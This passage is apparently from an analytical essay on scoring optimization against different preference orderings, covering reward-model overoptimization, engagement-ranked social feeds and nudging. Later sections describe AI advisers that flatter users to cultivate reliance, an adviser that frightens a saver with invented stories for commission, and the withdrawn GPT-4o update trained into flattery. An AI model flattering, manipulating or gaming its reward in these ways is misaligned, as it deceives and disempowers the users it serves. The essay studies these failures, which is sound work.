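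The optimization method also matters. When Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning and best-of-n at equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning initially had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but later reached a higher peak gold score. Even ideal versions of the two methods generally differ on short outputs. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, for single-step outputs, these ideal versions give exactly the same probabilities only if the reward rises with the logarithm of the percentile. When a text's reward is a sum of local rewards, the difference per step approaches zero as the text gets longer.

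These results show that the training objective's ranking doesn't determine what a trained model will produce. Showing that a particular model ranks replies in some other way would also require testing candidate orderings against its behavior, as with the writer's twenty picks.

Search bits measure what a search did, so "the AI's ordering" should mean the ordering the search follows. For a best-of-n filter, that is the reward model's ordering. For a trained generator, the training objective is only a first guess at that ordering, and testing could show the guess is wrong. The training objective is still the right ordering for scoring the output when the question is whether training achieved its aim.

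### Scoring the person by the AI's ordering

The case for using the reward model's ordering is mostly practical. It is the easiest ordering in this comparison to obtain, because a company can compute every candidate's score without asking anyone. It also explains exactly why the filter kept one draft and discarded another.

But the resulting number contains almost no information about the reward model. The best of 1,000 gets 9.4 bits under whichever ordering picked it. That ordering could come from a proxy trained on 300,000 comparisons, a proxy trained on too few to beat chance, or a formula that ranks texts by scrambling their letters. As with the writer whose picks defined her preferences, the search is measured by the same ordering it used to choose, so the result depends only on n.

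Under the reward model's ordering, a reply that exploits a flaw in the scoring also gets as many bits as a reply that deserves the same score. The more candidates a search examines, the more likely it is that the winner's score is an overestimate. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overvalued the item.

This distorts the person's share most when her judgment matters most. Suppose, in the invented example, that the AI shows a person the top four of 1,000 replies. Near the top, a higher proxy score means a lower gold score, so a person who can recognize gold quality picks the reply the AI ranks fourth. Its average gold score is 0.31, against 0.09 for the reply the AI would have sent. An unselected reply averages 0.49, so a smaller search would have served her better. Under the AI's ordering, however, her pick scores −1.08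 bits, the same score she would get if she were trying to pick the worst reply.

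## A social media feed ranked by engagement

A social media platform and its user divide the work much as the AI and the café owner did. The platform gathers the posts the user could see, scores them and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. The user then selects by liking, replying, reposting or staying to read more. This differs from the logo example in two ways. Nobody asks the user to keep the best post, so a "pick" can be anything from an angry reply to two minutes spent looking at a post. The platform also trains its ranking on these picks, so what she selects today affects which posts it shows her later.

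All four preference orderings apply to this feed. The training objective is a score built from predicted engagement. The user's momentary preferences determine what she does with the posts, and her considered interests might be what she would want to have read when she looks back in the evening. The designer's objective could be advertising revenue, but a company that only wanted happy users might still train on engagement, because it has plenty of data on clicks and can't easily observe happiness.

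Feeds also have a natural default, which is to show posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. This default isn't perfectly neutral, because a ranked feed influences whom people follow.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this default with the ranked feed of Twitter, now X. At about that time, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

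In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, covering the screen so the person didn't see them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to a political out-group, meaning people on the other side.

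| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with newest-first, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to an out-group | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Wanted, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanted, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the ranking worked when judged by their behavior. But it was only slightly better than no ranking at giving users what they said they wanted, and it was worse for political tweets.

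If we treat each scale as a bell curve and convert the average to bits, as with the writer's second ordering, the ranking's search comes to roughly 0.65 net bits towards anger and 0.07 towards what users said they wanted. For political tweets, it comes to roughly 0.19 net bits away from what users said they wanted. These figures include only search bits, because the audit didn't record what anyone clicked.

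Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by the survey answers. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking. It also contained fewer partisan tweets, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A feed built on stated preferences could therefore become an echo chamber.

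The test was mild because keeping ten tweets out of twenty applies at most 1 bit of selection, and Twitter's ranking had already chosen about half of the pool. A platform could search far more posts for respectful ones from the other side. In another variation, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. But the researchers chose the tie-breaking rule, so the user's preferences no longer determined all of that feed's ordering.

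### Values and replies on X

In a newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users in September and October 2024, asking about their values instead of individual posts. Users reported how much each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, which include caring, tradition and hedonism, mattered to them. A language model trained on human judgments then labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed, and the researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked "For You" feed.

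The ranking favored posts expressing rule conformity, societal security and tradition, and demoted posts expressing caring and dependability. To see whether this suited users, Epstein and colleagues correlated how each person ranked the 19 values with the values expressed in different sets of posts.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
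| What the ranking favors | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What they repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| What they like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| What they reply to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but the ranking favors posts that fit those values less well. In a second study, the figure was 0.04 for Republicans and −0.20 for Democrats. Users didn't fully notice the mismatch. On average, members of both parties thought the ranking leaned slightly towards their values.

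Epstein and colleagues trace the mismatch partly to a tension within users. Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* says that people look for content that fits their values but "react to content that provokes or offends us". The article also says that users engage more with content they disagree with, which overstates the finding. Likes and reposts made up most of the engagement, and people gave them to posts that fitted their values, with replies the only exception to this pattern.

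Replies were 6.8% of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If we apply that weight to actual replies and count every other action as one like, replies make up about two-thirds of the weighted total. A few angry replies could therefore outweigh many more approving likes.

This explanation is plausible but not established. The study was observational and recorded only 961 engagement events with value labels, from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the finding about replies is based on about 65 events. The weights may also have changed. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, told users in August 2026 that the algorithm no longer favored replies in general. Bier said the reply predictor had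 been the largest cause of people seeing posts designed to make them angry, and that boosting it for friends' posts had cut such posts roughly tenfold.

The results for likes and replies also make momentary preferences harder to define. If a user likes one post and argues under another, the first ranks higher by her likes and the second by her replies. The engagement score combines the two using weights the company chose. Anyone counting selection bits under her momentary preferences has to say which action counts as the pick.

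### A fast system and a reflective one

People may keep reading what they don't want to read. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to eating a whole bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping someone takes it away.

Their model divides a user into two decision-makers. A fast system responds to the item on the screen, and a reflective system plans ahead. The model treats the reflective system's preferences as the person's real ones. It uses four numbers:

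- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective system while it is still interested.
- *W* is what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective system still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the fast system, which then goes on to the next item before the reflective system can leave.

The part of the session that she wants lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each gains her v − W. After that she would like to stop, but the fast system keeps her for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs her W. Adding the two parts gives

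session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the net value would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all.

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and suppose the platform makes its content steadily harder to put down.

| p | Items per session | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (exactly 5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

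The platform sees sessions double in length and then sees the user quit. If it had instead improved the content, keeping p at 0 and raising q to 8/9, sessions would also have lasted nine items, but the net value would have been 9 instead of 1. The company can't distinguish these two cases by session length alone, so it could choose the wrong one even if it cared only about its users. At p = 0.8, a count based on momentary preferences would treat all nine items as the user's choices, although on average she would rather have skipped four.

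Offering more choice doesn't necessarily solve this. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to a screen of previews, such as video thumbnails. The user looks at them in random order and takes the first that hooks her fast system. If none does, her reflective system chooses the best one or decides to leave. Suppose for simplicity that each preview has a 20% chance of hooking her fast system, regardless of its value to her reflective system, and that she always picks something.

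| Previews shown | Bits needed to name the pick | How often the reflective system decides | Net percentile bits, reflective ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 64% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 41% | 0.64 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 11% | 0.30 |

Specifying a pick from ten previews takes more bits than specifying one from four, but the pick benefits her less than half as much. Her reflective system would choose better from ten than from four, but it rarely makes the choice. Kleinberg and colleagues find that a platform maximizing engagement tends to show more options than is best for the user, though they also construct a case where it shows fewer.

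A user might try to train the feed instead. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a person whose reflective system determines whether she engages with an item and whose fast system determines for how long. The algorithm maximizes total engagement, so by default it recommends tempting items that keep people engaged longer. She can change this by refusing them, but she gives up whatever she would have got from each item she refuses.

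Suppose a tempting item is worth 0.8 to her on reflection and a better one is worth 1. Refusing one tempting item loses 0.8, and each better item that follows gains back 0.2. She needs four of those to break even, so refusing pays only if she looks more than five steps ahead. In general, she has to look further ahead than

(value of the better item) / (difference between the two values).

If she is more short-sighted than that, she goes along with the algorithm's preferences. A "not interested" button makes steering easier. If the effort of pressing it is set at 0.1 and tempting items hold her twice as long as better ones, the threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has access to their strategies, so real users may find steering harder.

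Any count that scores each choice separately will misjudge steering. When she refuses a tempting item to steer the feed, she gets nothing instead of 0.8, so the refusal looks like a mistake under both her momentary and her reflective preferences. The benefit appears only in later recommendations, where a simple count would credit it to the platform's search.

### Scoring one reply under two orderings

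Suppose a user replies to an infuriating post. By her momentary preferences, which govern her replies, the post beats 90% of the posts in the newest-first default. By her stated preferences, it beats only 20%. The post scores 3.32 bits under the first ordering and 0.32 under the second. A random draw scores 1.44 bits on average, and subtracting this leaves 1.88 and −1.12. Her reply therefore counts as successful optimization by her momentary preferences but as worse than chance by her stated ones.

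Both figures include the platform's search. To isolate the contribution of her pick, we need to know what else was on the screen. If the posts she saw averaged −1.3 net bits under her stated preferences, her pick contributed +0.18, because the post she replied to scored above that average. The loss would then come from the search, although the search learned from her earlier replies.

The correlations from X can't be used in the earlier conversions, which gave −0.61 net bits for the best of four at a correlation of −0.5. Those conversions need a correlation between two rankings of the same *posts*. Epstein and colleagues correlated rankings of 19 *values*, and a user can want to see one post much more than another that expresses the same values.

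Estimating both kinds of bits would take four sets of data from the same people:

- a random sample of the posts the platform could have shown them, to establish the default;
- every post they saw, with its position on the screen;
- everything they did with each post, including scrolling past it;
- their own ratings of both the sampled and the displayed posts, fine enough to rank them.

No study described here has all four. Milli and colleagues have ratings but no clicks on individual tweets, and they compared averages of ten-tweet lists to learn what the ranking amplifies. Epstein and colleagues have clicks but no ratings of individual posts. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommendations, comes closer by combining stated interests, exposure and clicks. For 77% of its 698 users, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. But clicks on a category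 such as sport can't show whether someone wanted one football story more than another.

Even with complete data, the way each ordering is measured could distort the comparison. If a user answers "yes" to 40% of tweets, each of those tweets ties for first place and scores 1.32 bits, the most any tweet can score. Clicks are much rarer. The X study recorded 961 labelled engagement events against 31,536 views, or about 3%. If we rank every post that got a response above every post that didn't, each response scores about 5 bits. The gap between 5 bits and 1.32 would mostly reflect that people say "yes" more often than they click. Both orderings need a similarly fine scale before we can infer much about the person from the difference.

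### Survey answers are also given in a moment

Economists have generally trusted behavior more than surveys, because what people say may not predict what they do, and they may give the answer they think the researcher wants. In the Twitter audit, participants rated about twenty tweets in one sitting, which doesn't encourage calm reflection. Like engagement, a survey answer could just reflect a momentary preference, in this case the wish to seem thoughtful.

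The audit gives some evidence that people's answers were not purely self-flattering. Ranking by those answers removed mainly hostility towards their own side, whereas people trying to look fair-minded would probably have rejected hostile tweets about their opponents too. Still, some people may not think that attacking the other party makes them look bad.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) tried to reduce this bias by having 20 young adults build a news feed for an invented person. The participants built feeds with more reliable sources than an engagement-ranked feed, and found their own feeds more satisfying. But Kim and colleagues excluded four people whose stated preferences matched their behavior, so the study can't show how often the two differ. People choosing for someone else may also pick what they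 consider proper rather than what they want for themselves.

Another approach is to ask people for general rules in advance. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes controls that let users set how much weight their feed gives to each of Schwartz's values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users could build feeds that reflected their chosen values and differed substantially from engagement-ranked feeds. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become echo chambers of values, but also suspected that many people want to see diverse posts.

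Researchers can also ask people afterwards what they think of the time they spent. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with those based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but it left them feeling less well off and less inclined to use the service again. Enjoyment can therefore differ from later approval, so asking "did you like it?" may measure the same thing as counting clicks.

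Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. Compared with a newest-first feed, the engagement-ranked feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, people whose feed limited the influence of extreme users enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-ranked feed. Because people reported on their experience weekly rather than reacting to single posts, the result depends less on a single moment, although it is still self-reported.

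Waiting longer before asking creates another difficulty. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) points out that what a feed shows people may change their values over time. Someone who approves of an angry feed after a year may have thought it over or just got used to it.

For these reasons, survey answers are best treated as evidence about considered interests, which philosophers and economists define more strictly. Researchers could partly test how good this evidence is by asking the same people to rate the same posts again a week later, without showing them their earlier answers. If the new ratings agreed with the old ones no better than with the clicks, there would be little reason to trust the survey over the clicks.

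## Risky choices and a persuasive adviser: what counts as a considered ordering

Percentile bits require an ordering that can compare any two outcomes, and a person's considered interests may not provide one. She may never have decided how much risk she is willing to take, or her answer may depend on how the question is worded. An AI that advises her for months may also change her answer.

### Telling an AI what one wants

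*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares two ways of telling an AI how to make risky choices. Participants chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would face similar pairs on their behalf. Afterwards they made 13 new choices. For each person, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received the first 13 choices and another received the written instructions. The researchers counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted correctly. One randomly drawn decision, made by the person or by an AI, determined a bonus, so careless instructions could cost participants money. The analysis covers 267 American adults.

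| What the AI knew about the person | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her first 13 choices | 73% |
| Her first 13 choices | 74% |

Past choices beat written instructions by a small but statistically clear margin. The third row suggests that people's trouble putting their preferences into words explains most of the gap. Two past choices from the harder pairs were enough to match the instructions.

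Results varied a lot between participants. Past choices worked better for 46% of them and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People were also poor judges of which described them better. When Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two AIs to act for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing.

The experiment treats the new choices as the truth about what each person wants. In this report's terms, it measures how well an AI can predict momentary preferences, and some of the lotteries show why a person might not endorse those on reflection. For example, many people who prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40 switch to the $40 when both chances are divided by four, which leaves a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40. (The amounts are invented.) Expected utility theory doesn't allow this switch,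 because dividing both chances by four also divides both expected utilities by four, so the same option should still rank higher. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one reversal of this general kind. Each further reversal lowered the accuracy of the written instructions by about 4 percentage points and that of past choices by under 3.

Despite a reversal like this, she can still rank the four gambles, with the certain $30 first, then the 80% chance of $40, then the 20% chance of $40, then the 25% chance of $30. But she could face a two-stage gamble in which she has a 75% chance of getting nothing and otherwise chooses between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40. She chooses the chance of $40 if she decides in advance and looks only at the overall odds, but takes the $30 if she waits until she has survived the first stage. Her ranking of the same two options depends on when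 she decides, and it isn't clear which ranking is her considered one.

Past choices can also mislead an AI about the reasons behind them. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine language models up to 40 choices by an invented user, who always favored the same moral value paired with the same superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes casually. The models then had to predict the user's choice when the styles were switched between the two values. They picked the option with the user's preferred value only 30% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%. Explicit instructions to follow the value didn't bring them up to 50%. Since the users were invented, nobody could ask them what they would have chosen. Still, an AI could predict a real person's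 choices correctly for months and go wrong the first time her values and her habits favored different options.

### What a fully informed self would want

One way to correct momentary preferences is to imagine the person without her ignorance and mistakes. In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want. This may differ from what the informed version would want for herself. Someone who knows a city perfectly doesn't need a map, but she would want her uninformed self to carry one.

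*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) discusses several related ideals. The philosopher Richard Brandt described a judge who is fully informed, imaginative, impartial and calm. Roderick Firth's ideal observer was omniscient. Yudkowsky, whose measure of optimization started this discussion, proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

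Philosophers including David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned in the 1990s whether a person has exactly one such informed self, and so exactly one informed ordering. Knowing what a life is like may require living it, and living one life changes how a person experiences the next. Someone who learns about a quiet religious life and then a career in politics might rank them differently from someone who learns about them in the opposite order. An informed self might also be so unlike the actual person that its advice has little authority over her. It might even see her ordinary life as she would see life after a severe brain injury.

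A defender could answer that the account needs to hold only where every reasonable order of learning leads to the same ranking. That is plausible, but it leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked.

More information would not necessarily settle the lottery choices either. Participants already saw the odds, the average payment and the variability of each lottery. If someone explained to a participant that two of her choices conflicted with expected utility theory, she might change one, but she couldn't tell from the explanation which. She might also reasonably keep both.

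No one can consult the informed self, either. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person could ever reach that state, and they cite work showing that it is impossible in general to learn people's biases from their behavior. Someone who chooses a high-fee investment may have misunderstood the fee or may not mind paying it. An observer has to make assumptions about her mistakes before inferring what she wants from her choices.

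### Better off, as judged by themselves

In their book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue for steering people towards better choices without removing any options. They count a choice as better if it leaves people better off by their own judgment, which seems to avoid any appeal to hypothetical selves.

Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, objects that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two readings of "judged by themselves". On the broad reading, the phrase means the judgment people would make without errors. This applies to many nudges, but it no longer works as a rejection of paternalism because a planner has to decide what counts as an error. On the narrower reading, people actually want to make the choices that the nudge encourages, as when someone trying to quit smoking asks for help. This covers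 far fewer cases, mainly problems of self-control, which Sugden argues are relatively rare, according to the summary in *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 2* (2019). Sugden (2017) adds that *Nudge* would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either reading.

Sunstein (2018), in *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves*, a comment on Sugden's 2016 paper, uses surveys to address whether nudges make people better off by their own judgment. Strong majorities in the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Australia support nudges towards healthy lifestyles. This is good evidence that people accept such policies, but weaker evidence about what is better for any one of them, because a person can support putting salad at the front of a cafeteria and still would rather have had the chips. Sunstein accepts that the "as judged by themselves" criterion has difficult cases, which may require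 asking people directly about their welfare or looking at what informed people actively choose.

The difficult cases include those where a person's judgment differs before and after the nudge. The engineer might have sent whichever draft her email app put first, the apology or the plain answer, and been equally glad of it a week later. She would then approve of either design, so we couldn't use her own judgment to rank the drafts.

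### Ranking only where choices never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) rank option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If she chooses x in some circumstances and y in others, they leave the pair unranked. Their rule requires no theory of what she really wants. They prove that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices ranks fewer pairs.

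Suppose a saver is considering five savings plans, A to E. When an assistant puts the average return at the top of each description, she ranks them A, B, C, D, E. When it puts the worst year at the top, she ranks them C, A, E, B, D. Both versions contain the same accurate figures. The rankings match on six of the ten pairs: A beats B, D and E; B beats D; and C beats D and E. They differ on the other four: A and C, B and C, B and E, and D and E.

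The six agreed comparisons form a *partial order*. It leaves some pairs unranked, but the rankings it does give are consistent, so if A beats B and B beats D, then A also beats D. Bernheim and Rangel's rule never produces circles, but it doesn't always give a partial order. Suppose someone chooses x over y, y over z, z over x, and x from all three. Then x ranks above y and y above z, but x and z are unranked, because she has chosen each when the other was available. This can't happen with the saver, because under each description she has one full ranking and follows it whichever plans are on offer.

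Suppose the five plans are equally likely by default. Nobody knows whether an unranked plan should count as at least as good as the one being scored. Counting all the unranked plans that way gives the lowest possible score, and counting none of them that way gives the highest.

| Plan | Ranked above it | Unranked against it | Percentile bits | Net of a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | C | 1.32 to 2.32 | +0.38 to +1.38 |
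| B | A | C, E | 0.32 to 1.32 | −0.62 to +0.38 |
| C | – | A, B | 0.74 to 2.32 | −0.20 to +1.38 |
| D | A, B, C | E | 0 to 0.32 | −0.94 to −0.62 |
| E | A, C | B, D | 0 to 0.74 | −0.94 to −0.20 |

Each score is now an interval. Ending up with A is better than chance and ending up with D or E is worse, however one ranks the unranked pairs. Ending up with B or C could be better or worse than chance, depending on how one ranks them.

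The saver's own contribution also becomes an interval. Suppose the assistant shows her only B and C, and she takes C. If the average-return ranking is right, the search adds 0.09 bits and her pick subtracts 0.29. If the worst-year ranking is right, the search adds 0.38 bits and her pick adds 1.00, which makes her share of the total 72%.

Eight full rankings are compatible with the six agreed comparisons. Averaging C across them gives a single number, 1.55 bits, but it weights all eight equally, even though she has never expressed six of them.

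It is safer to look for evidence that one of the saver's rankings rests on a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misunderstood her options. In their example, someone chooses one thing when the information is spoken and another when part of it is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is a better guide. Likewise, if the saver misread the worst-year figures, we can discard the ranking she based on them, and every interval shrinks to a single number.

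Asking her which ranking to trust is of limited help, because her answer would be another choice, also made at a particular time and in response to a particular description. One could then ask whether to trust that choice, and so on without end.

Adding descriptions never makes the intervals narrower and often makes them wider. An AI that can describe the same plans in thousands of ways might find a description that reverses the person's preference between any given pair. If it succeeded with all ten pairs, every plan's interval would run from 0 to 2.32 bits, and the scores couldn't distinguish one plan from another. Bernheim and Rangel anticipate this problem and suggest leaving out situations that confuse or manipulate the person. Somebody must then decide which descriptions are manipulative before any bits are counted.

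The top of the interval also has the same circularity as the writer's picks. If the saver chooses a plan from all five under any description that counts, no other plan can rank above it, so its highest possible score is always the full 2.32 bits.

### An adviser that builds reliance

An adviser can change what a person does without changing what she wants. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of someone who follows driving directions for a year and can no longer find the way alone. Her destination never changed, but she got out of the habit of overruling the directions.

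Oberman models this with a number ε, the person's reliance. In each round of advice, she does what the adviser directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Reliance changes from one round to the next according to

new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε means that reliance grows more slowly as it approaches 100%.

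The adviser acts to gain approval, and a more reliant person approves more because she second-guesses the advice less. In each round, the adviser can give its most helpful answer or *cultivate* reliance with a message that is more flattering or engaging but slightly less useful. Cultivating reduces approval in the current round but increases it in every later round.

In Oberman's numerical example, cultivating reliance lowers approval by 0.1 units and closes 1% of the remaining gap to full reliance. Full reliance would add 1 unit of approval per round, and each round counts 5% less than the one before. Reliance doesn't fade during a session but returns to zero when it ends. Cultivating in the first round therefore raises reliance by 0.01 and adds 0.01 units of approval to each later round. In a fifteen-round session, the discounted gain over the fourteen later rounds is 0.097 units, just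 less than the 0.1 lost. In a sixteen-round session, it is 0.102. The adviser's best strategy is therefore to cultivate in sixteen-round sessions but never in fifteen-round ones.

The change at sixteen rounds is small at first. The next table applies the same reasoning to longer sessions.

| Session length | Rounds spent cultivating | Reliance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
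| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| No end | 64 | 47% |

Oberman measures the loss against the person's *initial* utility, meaning what she valued before she met the adviser. In the example, she can do a hard task she values at 1 or an easy one she values at 0. On her own, she always does the hard task. Both the adviser's messages direct her to the easy one, so at 47% reliance she does the hard task only 53% of the time. If the two tasks are equally likely by default, the hard one scores 1 bit and the easy one 0, and her average falls from 1 bit to 0.53. Her approval of the adviser rises over the same period, so a count based on approval would show an improvement.

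Suppose she is equally reliant on an adviser who always recommends the hard task. She does it every time and averages 1 bit, so percentile bits show no loss. In Oberman's terms, she can still guarantee herself only 0.53, because the adviser could start recommending the easy task. Bits of optimization measure results, so they can miss a loss of control that hasn't yet affected any result.

The model shows that changing only the length of the relationship can create an incentive to build reliance. It doesn't show that real assistants follow this strategy, and its numbers are illustrative. It also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead. The person's utility stays fixed throughout, and Oberman leaves changes in what the person wants to future work.

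### When the adviser changes what she wants

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists preference change among the difficulties that even supporters of aligning AI with human preferences recognize. Carroll and colleagues model preference change by giving a person a separate utility function for each state of mind and letting the AI's actions change her state of mind.

In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, he values each round at −100 if the AI shows him one and at 10 if it doesn't. After one exposure he becomes a believer, and these values change to 100 and −100. The totals over ten rounds are as follows.

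| Preferences used for scoring | AI always shows them | AI never does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial ones | −1,000 | 100 |
| Those he has in each round | 800 | 100 |
| His final ones | 1,000 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues follow Bob's case, where initial preferences seem to be the right choice, with that of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer considers nudging her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised, she is glad she was nudged and wants more nudges. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other AI should leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only these numbers can give both answers. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends partly on how much the model leaves out. A fuller description could record that the conspiracy theories are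 false, but somebody would still have to decide that this matters.

The saver's case shows the difference between learning and manipulation more clearly. Suppose she first ranks five plans A, B, C, D, E. After a year with an AI adviser, she ranks D first, keeps the others in the same order, and moves her money into D. In one version, the adviser showed her that A, B and C charge fees she had overlooked, and she checked the figures herself. In the other, the adviser's owner earns a commission on D, and the adviser frightened her with invented stories about people who lost everything in the other plans.

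| Ordering used to score D | Learning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial preferences | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Her later preferences | 2.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| What she would endorse if she knew the facts and how the adviser persuaded her | 2.32 bits | 0.32 bits |

If we measure by her initial preferences, the adviser gets no credit for teaching her something true, and if we measure by her later preferences, it gets full credit for deceiving her. Only the last row separates the two cases, but that is because the example assumes she would keep her new ranking if she had been taught something true and drop it if she had been deceived.

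In practice, the answer may depend on which version of the person reflects. The saver didn't know about the fees a year ago, and now she may be too frightened to think clearly about A, B and C, even after someone tells her that the stories were false. Reflection that starts from a manipulated state of mind can also end up approving of the manipulation. Bob is an extreme case, because as a believer he would want the AI to keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he stopped believing in them.

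Using the person's initial preferences doesn't reliably solve the problem, since they may result from earlier manipulation. If Bob is already a believer when the scoring starts, an AI that serves his initial preferences will keep him one. Serving initial preferences can also lead to a life that the person comes to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become and remain one, although he dislikes the life as soon as he has it.

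Another option is to use the preferences the person would have developed without the AI. This excludes the influence of the invented stories, but it again gives the adviser no credit for pointing out the fees if the saver would never have noticed them herself.

Carroll and colleagues also propose accepting an AI's influence only if every state of mind the person could reach considers the result at least as good as having no AI. This is close to Bernheim and Rangel's rule, but it requires agreement across states of mind instead of descriptions. It has a similar drawback, since the only policy that passes for both Bob and Diana is to do nothing. If the saver's two rankings have equal standing, D scores between 0.32 and 2.32 bits in both versions of her story.

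Evidence about how the adviser changed her mind could narrow that interval. An investigator could check whether the claims about fees were true, whether the saver could verify them, and whether she kept her new ranking after learning about the commission. This is much easier than finding out what she would want if she were fully informed, although someone must still judge which kinds of persuasion are legitimate. That judgment is unnecessary for outcomes that get the same score under both rankings. For example, both rankings put E last, so if the adviser had moved her money into E, the result would score 0 bits under either one.

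## A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings

Oberman's adviser, which flatters people to gain their approval, exists only in a mathematical model. In April 2025, OpenAI trained an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, partly on users' approval and released it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become too flattering.

All four orderings can be identified in this case. Users express their momentary preferences through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI states the designer's objective in the Model Spec, its published principles for its models. The training objective is the combined reward that OpenAI used. The users' considered interests are what they would want from the chatbot after using it for months and thinking it over, and OpenAI describes no test that measured these.

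### What changed, and what the tests showed

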